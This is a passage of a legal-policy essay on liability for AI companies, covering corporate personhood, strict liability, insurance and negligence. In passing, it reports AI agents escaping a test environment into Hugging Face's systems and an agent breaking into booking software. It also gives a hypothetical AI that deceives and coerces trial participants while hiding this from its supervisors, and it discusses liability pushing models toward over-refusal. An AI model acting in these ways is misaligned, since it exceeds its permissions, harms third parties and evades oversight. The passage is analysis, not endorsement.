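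Developers could try to meet the first condition by programming moral constraints into a system or by training it on examples of good decisions. List expects explicit constraints to be easier to verify and training to come closer to human judgement. He also mentions a proposal for an "ethical black box", a recorder like those on aircraft that would let investigators reconstruct what a system did. If developers can't make a system responsible but people still want to use it, he suggests strict liability for its owners or operators. The whole scheme is meant to stop companies from handing risky decisions to software and then pleading that "the algorithm did it".

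*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's paper in the same journal, disputes both halves of the rule. It argues that moral AI may be technically impossible, and that banning systems without it could do more harm than good. Doctors often misdiagnose patients, so a more accurate diagnostic system would be worth having even if it could not reason about ethics, provided that regulators kept checking its performance. The comment also describes AI that can reason as largely conceptual. That is no longer true, because current models reason at length before they answer, though they may not reliably act on sound moral judgements.

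List would allow the diagnostic system if somebody accepted liability for it, but the comment argues that this is unfair. List's argument starts from cases in which everyone, including the developer and the users, took proper care. It seems odd to fill a gap in responsibility by making one of them answer for more than they did. The comment instead proposes no-fault insurance, which would compensate patients without holding anyone liable.

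This objection holds only if making someone pay means judging them morally responsible. If the duty to pay is only a cost of running a risky system, it implies no such judgement. Insurance also raises the question of fairness, because somebody has to fund it. If developers pay the premiums, they bear much the same cost as they would under strict liability. If taxpayers fund the scheme, people who never used the system will pay for its mistakes.

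The comment's better argument is that the only obvious candidates to accept the liability are the people or companies that already answer for a business, in which case List's rule amounts to ordinary corporate responsibility. This seems right for most commercial AI. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI was already answerable for them, and nobody had to decide first whether the agents were moral agents.

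The comment also argues that no one controls an adaptive AI tool the way a board controls a company, because its programmers lose contact with it once it is on the market. This argument, like Scherer's worry about learning systems, applies to a model released with open weights but not to one offered as a service.

### Duties without a person's rights

*Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs* (Sepinwall, 2015) describes two conflicting worries among people who write about the moral status of companies. If companies are not moral agents, we cannot blame them for their wrongs, but if they are, we may have to grant them moral rights and legal rights to match. The philosopher Thomas Donaldson tried to remove both worries. He held that a company is a moral agent, which we can hold responsible much as we would a human being, but not a moral person, so it lacks many of a person's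 rights. Sepinwall is sympathetic to this strategy but thinks it fails in the form its supporters have given it.

Donaldson's position needs a reason why something can have duties without rights. Some philosophers deny that this is possible, arguing that anyone who must respect the rights of others can demand the same respect in return. List thinks it is possible, because having duties depends on abilities such as weighing reasons and acting on them, whereas having rights for one's own sake depends on having experiences. A company may be able to weigh reasons, but it has no experiences. Conversely, a newborn baby has full moral rights but no duties.

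On this account a company can still have what List calls derivative rights, which the law grants because they serve other people. A university needs to own buildings and hire staff to teach, so it has those rights for the sake of its students and the public. The same goes for an AI company's property rights in its models. If the company claims free-speech protection for what its chatbot writes, it would have to show that the protection benefits the people who use the chatbot or read its output.

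*Zombies Incorporated* reaches a similar result while denying that companies are agents in the full sense. It argues that anything with a human kind of mind deserves an important type of moral concern, that we should not give companies this concern, and that they therefore do not have that kind of mind. They resemble the zombies in philosophical thought experiments, which behave like people but have no inner life. The paper still favours praising and blaming companies to a limited extent, because this may lead them to behave better.

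An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, applies Dewey's method to punishment and calls the personhood debate a "red herring" for much the same reason. The law might be justified in convicting companies even if they are not persons, because convictions deter, or in sparing them even if they are, because a conviction hurts innocent employees and shareholders.

### The three views compared

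In the table below, the legal person column describes personhood only as a legal device, which is compatible with either of the other views. The group agent column follows List's account.

| | Composite tool | Legal person | Group agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who owes the duty?** | The controllers, and anyone else who uses the company | The company, and any individuals to whom the law gives duties of their own | The company, along with the people who carried out, authorised or designed what it did |
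| **Who pays?** | The people who used the company carelessly, and the company's assets as part of the tool | The company, up to the value of what it owns | The company, from assets or insurance, and individuals for their own part |
| **Who can be blamed?** | Only people | Personhood alone doesn't settle this | Both the company and people |
| **Can the company claim rights?** | Only where they protect people's interests | Yes, those that the law grants | Yes, but only derivative rights |
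| **What control in advance is justified?** | Inspection, limits on use, and checks on the people in charge | Conditions on incorporation or on the activity, within constitutional limits | Proof that the company can weigh moral reasons and act on them, with money set aside for harm |

In an ordinary case, the three views lead to the same lawsuit. If a solvent company's chatbot gives a customer careless medical advice, the customer sues the company, which pays. None of the views gives a director immunity for his own conduct or prevents a legislature from requiring tests before release.

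The views conflict when the company can't pay all it owes. Suppose again that a company has $10 million in assets and owes its victims $50 million. If it is only a legal person with limited liability, the victims normally go without the other $40 million. On the tool view, they have a moral claim against controllers who failed to take reasonable care, and the law should recognise that claim. List would also hold individuals responsible, but only for the part each played, and any remaining blame would fall on the company, which has no money left.

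The two views also differ on criminal liability. If the board in the voting example releases the model and someone dies, List could support convicting the company even if no director was guilty of anything. A supporter of the tool view would want a conviction only if an individual had done wrong, and would otherwise leave the matter to civil claims and regulators.

The views can agree on whether to treat an AI company as a hazard. Being a legal person does not exempt anyone from safety rules; a motorist, for example, still needs a driving licence. Dewey quotes the legal scholar Ernst Freund, who in 1917 thought it natural for legislators to use company charters to impose restraints "which might not be readily imposed upon natural persons". His examples included banks, insurers and railways, all of which could own property and sue in their own names.

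A government could let an AI company own its models and enforce its contracts, but forbid it to release a model without an inspection or require it to keep enough money in reserve to pay for a serious accident. We hesitate to restrain human beings merely because they could do great harm, since they have their own lives to lead. A company has no such life, so any argument against restraining it has to appeal to the interests of its employees, investors and customers.

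If companies are agents, regulators have a further reason for caution. Unlike a machine, a company that pursues its own aims may try to get around a rule by moving a dangerous project to a subsidiary or to another country. Regulators would then have to watch how the company responds to each rule as well as how it runs its machines.

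## Strict liability for dangerous tools, and insurance for harms too large to pay

Regulators can restrain a hazard before it does harm, but courts have mostly acted afterwards, by deciding who pays. In *Powell v Fall*, an English case from 1880, sparks from a traction engine had set fire to a haystack. The court held that "if a person uses a dangerous machine, he should pay for the damage", and that the public was better off without a machine whose profits could not cover the damage. Ramakrishnan quotes the passage while arguing against applying the idea to AI.

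In an AI business, the model could be the dangerous machine and the company its keeper. On the composite tool view, the company could also be the machine, and its controllers the keepers. The existing rules, which judges developed for cars, tigers and dynamite, fit the model more easily than the company.

### Lending a dangerous thing

Florida's dangerous instrumentality doctrine makes an owner pay for harm that someone else causes. According to an analysis for the Florida House of Representatives (2019), the doctrine applies when the defendant owns a dangerous item and entrusts, leases or lends it to another person, who then negligently injures someone. The owner is liable even if the borrower seemed responsible. Miller (2022), writing for a Florida appeal court, traces the doctrine to a 1920 state supreme court decision. Courts decide which items count as dangerous. They began with fire,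 water and poisons, and later added cars, trucks, buses and golf carts. In 2018 the Florida Supreme Court added a multi-terrain loader, which Caterpillar's finance company had leased to a man clearing a residential lot.

Legislators have narrowed the doctrine. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, Florida responded to the loader case by giving companies that lease such equipment the same protection as car rental companies, which a federal statute already exempted. Private owners are still liable, but only up to a limit. In a case about a driver who hit a motorcyclist, the Florida Supreme Court (2023) held that the car's owner could owe at most $600,000.

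A court that applied the doctrine to AI would treat the model as the dangerous thing, the developer as its owner and a deployer or user as the borrower. The doctrine would apply once the developer handed over the model, whether or not anything escaped. Access through an API looks most like a loan, since the developer keeps the weights, while posting the weights online is closer to giving the model away. But the owner is liable only for the borrower's negligence. If a user gives an agent a sensible instruction and the agent breaks into a computer to carry it out, the user may not have been negligent. A developer also resembles a commercial lessor, a kind of owner that legislators have exempted.

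If courts applied the doctrine to the company itself, every shareholder would be liable when directors were careless, because shareholders own the company and entrust it to directors. That would abolish limited liability, which is a good reason to expect that no court will go so far.

Negligent entrustment, by contrast, depends on the lender's own fault. Under the usual rule, set out in the Second Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that courts often follow but need not, someone who supplies a thing is liable if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm, and the recipient then causes such harm. The usual example is a father who gives his car keys to a son he knows is drunk. An AI company would be in a similar position if its staff saw a customer using a model to probe hospital equipment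 for weaknesses and left the account open. A developer that has published its model's weights does not know who is using them, so a claimant would find it much harder to show what the developer knew.

This doctrine fits the composite tool view better than Florida's does. Directors who put a chief executive they know to be reckless about safety in charge of a dangerous company are like a car owner who lends the car to a driver known to be reckless. Their liability would depend on what they knew about the executive.

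### Tigers, dogs and reservoirs

The law professor Gabriel Weil, the main advocate of strict liability for advanced AI, compares frontier AI with a neighbour's pet tiger. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that you would expect compensation if the tiger bit off your hand, even if the neighbour had taken reasonable precautions. Under the Third Restatement, a claimant must show that the defendant owned or possessed a wild animal and that it caused physical harm of the kind that makes such an animal dangerous. Wild animals are kinds of animal that people do not generally domesticate and that are likely to injure someone unless restrained. The owner of a dog, by contrast, is strictly liable only if he knows or has reason to know that that particular dog is unusually dangerous.

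Most AI models are more like dogs than tigers, since millions of people use them daily without injury. But a developer whose tests show a model breaking out of its test environment has reason to know about a dangerous tendency. In this analogy, the model would be the animal, its keeper would be whoever controls and runs it, and an escape would be anything it does on systems it has no permission to use. A rule based on knowledge can discourage testing, because a company that tests less knows less about its model. The "reason to know" standard reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

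English law has a general rule about escapes, which comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), where a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held that anyone who puts land to an unusual use, by keeping something there that is likely to do harm if it escapes, must pay for the damage when it does. The dangerous thing must actually leave the premises, so in 1947 the House of Lords rejected a claim by an inspector injured when a shell exploded inside a munitions factory. On that reasoning, a chatbot that harms its own user has not escaped. OpenAI's agents did leave their test environment for Hugging Face's systems, but the English rule protects interests in land, so copying a dataset would not count as damage. Australia's highest court merged the rule into negligence in 1994.

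Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a smaller incident in Australia. A user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the booking software and gave him another customer's spot. Nobody was physically harmed, so an American court would have had no strict liability claim to hear, even if it treated the agent like a wild animal.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

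American courts also impose strict liability on people who carry on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under the Second Restatement, a court weighs six factors:

1. whether the activity creates a high degree of risk to people, land or property;
2. how likely it is that any harm will be great;
3. whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
4. how uncommon the activity is;
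5. how unsuitable the place is;
6. whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

The Third Restatement requires only that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

In this doctrine, the dangerous thing is an activity, which for an AI company might be training, testing or releasing a powerful model. The keeper is whoever carries on the activity. Harm of the kind that makes the activity dangerous, such as injury from rock thrown by a blast, takes the place of an escape.

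Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that strict liability for ultrahazardous activities fits advanced AI. Developers keep making models better at breaking into computers, he argues, and safeguards are bound to be imperfect, so no amount of care by the developer removes the risk to digital infrastructure. He concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage rather than stolen data or lost money. A court could more easily extend the doctrine to an attack that shut down a hospital than to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

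The condition about common usage is harder to apply. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is clearly uncommon, because it takes enormous computing resources. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would weaken that argument every year. The Third Restatement's commentary also weakens it somewhat, because it treats the supply of electricity and gas as common even where a single company provides it, since the wires and pipes are everywhere. More than a billion people use AI, so a defendant could argue that chatbots are in common usage too. Weil's argument works better for a developer's internal experiments, such as the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

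Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that he does not expect judges to hold AI makers strictly liable under existing law, at least where they regard the technology as useful to society. The Second Restatement's sixth factor supports his prediction, and judges could reach the same result under the Third Restatement's test. Legislators, however, can declare an activity abnormally dangerous.

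The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would impose strict liability for developing, training and releasing frontier models. It covers only catastrophes, which include 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would owe the full amount and could then seek contributions from the others. Deployers, cloud hosts and users unconnected with the developer would owe nothing under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them. A developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously, and could not pass its liability to its customers by contract.

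The bill also counts as a developer anyone who controls the company through day-to-day authority over its models, but it exempts passive investors and board members without such authority. To that extent the bill matches the composite tool view, since the people running the company would be liable along with it.

### The shield for gun makers

A gun is a dangerous tool, but American law rarely makes its manufacturer pay when a criminal shoots someone. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over criminal misuse. It still allows some claims, including those over defective guns, negligent entrustment by sellers, and knowing violations of laws on the sale or marketing of guns. In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act barred a lawsuit in which Mexico blamed American manufacturers for arming drug cartels.

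Strict liability would have been unlikely even without the Act. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to impose it on sellers of highly dangerous items, as opposed to users. The Third Restatement's commentary explains that the danger comes from using guns improperly, not from selling them.

AI developers have no comparable federal protection. The reasoning behind the commentary would still help a developer if a criminal misused its model, especially if the model had open weights. It helps much less when the developer offers the model as a service, because the developer can then monitor how each customer uses the model and cut off access, which a gun maker cannot do with a rifle. It doesn't help at all when the developer's own agents do the harm during a test, since the developer is then the user.

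### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, starts from the fact that a developer keeps the profits from a powerful model while strangers bear part of the risk. Economists call this a negative externality. Governments can tax carbon emissions because they can roughly estimate the harm each tonne does, but nobody can say in advance how much risk a particular decision by an AI company adds. Weil expects harm from AI to be easier to trace to its source than climate damage. He would therefore make developers pay after harm occurs, without requiring victims to prove carelessness.

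*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that negligence is too weak a standard. When someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to consider whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether anyone should have built such a system while so little was known about making it safe. A company that had to pay for all the harm its system caused would have a reason to look for precautions that nobody had established yet.

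Compensation cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company, so Weil adds punitive damages for near misses, which the company would pay while it still had money. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, struggles to recruit volunteers, and deceives and coerces people into taking part while hiding this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Split among the 100 victims, this gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the compensation.

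Such an award faces two serious legal obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. The US Supreme Court also indicated in 2003 that punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and Weil's figure is 200 times. State judges or legislators could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, as Weil proposes, but they cannot change the constitutional limit.

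The size of the award also depends on the jury's estimate of the risk, which is very uncertain. If the jury put the risk at 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil answers that any policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. Weil also accepts that the threat of punitive damages deters only disasters that smaller, more likely incidents would precede. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, there would be no earlier near miss to sue over.

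### Benefits, misuse and the decision to release

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would make a developer bear all the costs of its model while receiving only part of the benefits. For example, if a developer must pay whenever someone harms himself using a model's answer about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, it will train the model to refuse such questions far more often than is good for the public. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably already driven some vaccines off the market.

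Weil replies that governments should reward such benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, and that the US Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to AI. He also thinks that liability would hold back innovation only where the risks exceeded the expected benefits. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy does not change what the developer gains or loses from each answer about medicines. Only a payment for giving that kind of answer would change that, and no legislature is likely to design one. Weil's reply may be good enough for the decision whether to build a model at all, but Ramakrishnan is more convincing about what the model should then say.

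Misuse raises a similar problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly anyone would make the developer pay for the theft just because its model taught well. Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill Weil helped design, avoids this result. The developer would be liable only if the system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the act or could reasonably have foreseen it. The thief intended the theft, so the developer would owe nothing. But the developer would have to pay if a user asked an agent to start a profitable internet business and the agent secretly stole people's identities instead.

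A legislature could also limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could define which capabilities qualify. Attacking a power grid without human help, finding flaws in sophisticated software, and finding flaws in simple software differ mainly in how much risk they create. Defenders also need models that can find flaws, so releasing one might prevent more attacks than it enabled. His objection is weaker against a law based on the size of the harm, like the Future of Life Institute's bill, because a court can count deaths more easily than it can classify capabilities.

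The two also disagree about activity levels, meaning how much of a risky activity someone does, as opposed to how carefully they do it. In a 2026 draft, Weil argues that when current science cannot predict or prevent a danger, no court can name a precaution the developer should have taken, so the developer cannot be found negligent. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a court can find that releasing the model at all was careless. He quotes an English judge's remark in 1951 that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, nobody should play there. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's misbehaviour unpredictable. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

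Ramakrishnan seems right about what courts can do. But he acknowledges that they sometimes refuse to judge whether a whole activity is worth its risks, and Weil reasonably predicts that they will be cautious with a new and profitable industry.

Strict liability might also discourage companies from keeping evidence. If a developer offers a model through an API, its logs may show that a hacker used it, but if the developer posts the weights, victims may never find out which model the hacker used. That gives every developer a reason to post the weights, which is the riskier form of release. Ramakrishnan argues that under negligence, the developer must also consider that a jury might find that choice careless. Under strict liability, the developer's liability would not depend on whether it had been careless.

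### When the company cannot pay

Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs a 0.1% risk each year of causing $500 billion in harm, and is strictly liable for all of it. Its engineers propose a precaution that costs $100 million a year and would halve the risk.

| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Expected loss per year now | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500 billion | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
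| The company alone | $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| The company and an insurer | $250 billion | $250 million | $125 million | $125 million |

The precaution is worth two and a half times as much to society as it costs, but the company would be spending $100 million to save only $10 million, because it can't lose more than it has. Even $20 billion probably overstates what victims could collect, since the company's value would collapse after such a disaster.

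Now suppose the law requires the company and its insurer together to be able to pay $250 billion. The insurer covers $230 billion and charges a premium equal to its expected loss. The precaution reduces that premium by $115 million and the company's own expected loss by $10 million, so it saves the company more than it costs. The same would be true of any requirement above $200 billion. But this depends on the insurer noticing the precaution and lowering the premium. If the premium were flat, the company would again save only $10 million.

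Ramakrishnan treats insolvency as a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would ruin the company, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, if it chose the safer release, a jury might find that it took reasonable care, and it would then owe nothing.

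That works only if escaping liability is worth more to the company than the precaution costs. For the $20 billion company in the table, it is worth at most $20 million a year, a fifth of the precaution's cost, so the company would reject the precaution under either rule. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for a very rich developer or a cheap precaution, but a poorly funded developer needs a requirement to hold assets or insurance whichever rule applies. The Future of Life Institute's bill contains no such requirement, so it would leave this company in the second row of the table.

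### The nuclear model

Nuclear power has long raised the same problem. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident in the United States at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap is now roughly $16 billion, and the country's reactor operators would jointly contribute most of it after an accident.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar arrangement for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or the people and infrastructure affected. The developer of the frontier model would be strictly liable to outsiders for such an event. Its liability would be capped and exclusive, so victims could not sue the deployer or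 anyone else. The developer would have to carry insurance.

Each part of the proposal is meant to make the risk insurable. Exclusive liability keeps insurers from covering the same disaster several times for different companies. A cap keeps premiums affordable, and Trout doubts that one much higher than $200 billion would make a developer more careful. He expects the developer would only reduce its activity. The developers that move fastest are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and compulsory insurance would make them pay for the risk before anything went wrong.

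Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. Engineers know how to run a reactor safely, and regulators can require them to do it, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He therefore argues that developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. In his view, a cap on liability makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims rather than prevent disasters.

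Trout answers that liability always has a cap in practice, because a company can't pay more than it has. Setting the legal cap well above that amount and requiring insurance up to it makes the company answer for more. The table supports this, since a company with $250 billion of capped liability and the means to pay it has far more reason to be careful than one with unlimited liability and $20 billion. Weil also favours compulsory insurance, with the required amount rising with a model's dangerous capabilities, so the two disagree only about who bears the loss above the cap and what happens if no insurer will sell enough cover. Weil's rule would bar a developer from deploying a system if it could neither find insurance nor raise enough capital to do without it. Trout expects governments to back insurers for losses the market can't cover.

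Government backing would make taxpayers pay for part of the risk. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* questions whether that is justified for a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly produce a public good.

### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer will pay for its mistakes, a problem called moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this problem. They can charge riskier customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover those who ignore safety standards, and fund safety research. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged policyholders to comply only on paper or hide information.

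Trout finds that insurers help least where the risks are small or fall on a company's own customers, since customers harmed by a bad product can go elsewhere. Insurers can help most where an accident would be catastrophic and would harm strangers, especially if companies are racing one another, are run by overconfident founders or could not pay for the damage. He thinks all of these conditions apply to frontier AI.

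Whether insurers reduce the risk depends largely on how the market is organised. Competing insurers have little reason to fund research that their rivals can use, and a strict insurer may lose customers to a lenient one. Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. It would cover the few major developers, and only for catastrophes. He would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns, because the developer would then still bear the risk. He thinks a broad requirement to buy modest cover for everyday risks would do less good. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund this research.

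His main evidence comes from nuclear power, where a single pool of insurers insures plants against claims by outsiders and sends engineers to inspect them. The operators also have a mutual insurer, whose members must join an industry safety body that carries out its own inspections. When one utility did not act on the safety body's warnings, the body passed them to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's top two executives. An AI insurer would have a harder job because reactors change slowly, while an inspector's report on an AI model may be out of date within months.

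### What developers can buy now

AI developers can buy ordinary cyber, professional liability and general liability insurance. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the vast majority of the risk from AI agents falls under such policies as "silent coverage", meaning that the policies neither mention nor exclude it and insurers have not priced it. A developer may believe it is covered and learn only after an accident that its insurer disagrees. Silent coverage also fails the test in the table, because an insurer that has not priced a risk cannot reward a company for reducing it.

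*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* reports that major insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. Other insurers are moving away from covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

Insurers typically exclude catastrophic risks from their policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the conditions for insuring a risk, including that insurers can assess its probability and severity and that the maximum loss is limited. A chatbot that misquotes a refund policy meets both conditions, but an AI-enabled pandemic meets neither. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. The insurer in the table would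 have to provide more than 700 times the $300 million.

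## What a duty of care asks of an AI company

Strict liability for AI is still mostly a proposal. Under current law, someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove that a company was careless, which in the United States means bringing a negligence claim. She must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less than reasonable care, that the breach caused her harm, and that courts award damages for that kind of harm.

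### Duty

The duty is easiest to establish for bodily injury and property damage. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must ordinarily take reasonable care, so a developer can owe the duty when it stores a model insecurely or tests it in-house, as well as when it sells access. The duty can also cover other people's crimes. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 Florida Supreme Court decision that an organisation possessing anthrax had to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

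Courts recognise a duty to prevent financial loss and emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. If a developer tests a sales agent carelessly and the agent defrauds a customer, or if its chatbot talks sexually to a child and leaves the child severely distressed, neither victim has a negligence claim under the existing rules. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on a report that accountants had carelessly prepared on a client's finances. New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable for negligence because they had no special relationship with the lender.

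Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One escapes and chatters about the markets, and a listener who buys shares on its advice loses money. The trader owes the listener nothing. The existing rules treat the developer of the fraudulent sales agent like this trader, which is hard to defend.

### Breach

American judges and scholars often explain reasonable care with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

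Suppose that monitoring an AI agent costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $5 million to $1 million. Because the monitoring costs less than the $4 million in expected harm it avoids, omitting it is careless on this test. Omitting it would be reasonable if it cost $6 million.

Jurors usually judge negligence without a formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. They can consider how the company tested the model, what its staff knew when they released it and how often it failed, without working out why it produced a particular output. Similarly, they can judge how an employer trained a driver without understanding the driver's brain.

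Lawyers can apply Hand's comparison to each additional precaution. The figures below come from Ramakrishnan's example of a developer that faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in harm.

| Safety programme | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost | Extra expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
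| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Even the comprehensive programme would benefit society by much more than it costs. But the developer can lose no more than the $5 billion it has, so its expected loss with the basic programme is only $50 million. To avoid that loss, it would spend another $40 million on the advanced programme but not another $190 million on the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan expects negligence liability to give this company a significant incentive to adopt either programme, but on his figures it would do so only for the advanced one, unless the company also fears for its reputation.

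### What other companies do

A developer may defend itself by showing that it took the same precautions as its competitors. Judge Learned Hand rejected that kind of defense in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. Two tugs had lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey, and working radios would have let the crews hear the storm warnings. Few tug owners had installed radios at the time, but Hand still held the owners of these two liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device and courts must decide what care requires. Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. Otherwise a handful of AI companies could avoid liability by all neglecting the same precaution.

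Industry custom can also count against a defendant. Several developers now watch for signs that a user is in mental distress, so a competitor that doesn't would have to explain why.

While industry practice is still forming, a court can look at the company's own promises. Many developers have made safety commitments to governments, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety protocols. A developer that broke its own protocol would have trouble explaining that at trial. But this gives developers a reason to write vague protocols, so courts should also consult outside testers and competitors' practices.

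The law professors Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi have suggested holding AI developers to a professional standard like the one for doctors. Courts usually let accepted medical practice define a doctor's duty, which gives doctors more influence over their own standard than Hand gave the tug owners. AI developers have no comparably settled practice, so it seems too early to trust them with that influence.

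### Causation and damage

The claimant must also prove that the company's carelessness caused the harm, not just that the model did. If a developer skipped a safety test and its model later gave dangerous advice, the claimant has to show that the test would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix it or hold the model back. Weil regards this as a serious obstacle, because nobody can trace how the model's inner workings produced the advice.

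Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In a 1962 case, a sailor fell overboard and his captain did not turn back to look for him, because nobody had seen the man for more than five hours. No one could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court still awarded full damages. In 1998, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

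These precedents would help most when the model's failure is the obvious explanation, and less when there is a strong competing cause. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and OpenAI has responded that he was already mentally ill.

Some harm may not legally count as damage. Suppose an agent repeatedly enters a company's database without deleting anything, and the company spends heavily to investigate and secure its systems. A human who did the same might have broken the federal computer-crime statute, but Ramakrishnan finds no remedy for the company in existing tort law. Hugging Face might have faced this difficulty if it had sued OpenAI for negligence, however careless the evaluation had been.

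### Two changes to the rules

Ramakrishnan proposes that judges make two changes. The first would widen the duty of care. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts, such as fraud, if a comparable human did them. The defrauded customer would then have a claim if she could show that the developer was careless. A duty based on the computer-crime statute could give the owner of the database the same kind of claim.

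He has good reason to keep the duty this narrow. A general duty to avoid causing distress could make a developer liable for retiring a chatbot that users had become attached to, such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in 2025. A general duty not to enable fraud could make a programming teacher liable if a pupil later used the lessons to steal.

The narrower duty has some precedent. In 2023 New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank allegedly knew or should have known that he was likely to do so. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is even closer to the wrong than the bank was, since it made the agent, while the bank only hired the employee. Developers have also promised governments that they would guard against such behaviour.

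The second change would make carelessness easier to prove. Normally a judge will not let a negligence case go to the jury unless the claimant offers evidence of carelessness. An old exception covers accidents that themselves suggest carelessness, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. Ramakrishnan would add a similar rule for models that malfunction badly. If a chatbot urged a child to commit suicide, or assured a psychotic man that his mother was plotting to kill him, the jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. The developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, and under a stronger version of the rule it would have to prove this.

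The rule would save claimants the cost of finding an expert. That cost may be high, because many people who understand frontier models work for the developers, used to work for them, or need their permission to study the models.

One objection is that claimants who need less evidence will uncover less, so the public will learn less about how AI companies behave. Ramakrishnan thinks it unfair to make a deserving claimant's case harder so that the public can learn more. He also points out that evidence of serious misconduct can increase an award, so lawyers would still look for it. The Raine family, for example, allege that OpenAI rushed a model to market over the objections of its safety researchers. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

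A stronger objection is that a chatbot's failure may be weaker evidence of negligence than a falling barrel is. A service that holds billions of conversations will probably produce some appalling answers even if its developer takes every reasonable precaution. The milder version of the rule can allow for this, because the jury may still decide that the failure was a rare one that reasonable care would not have prevented.

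### Judging the system's own conduct

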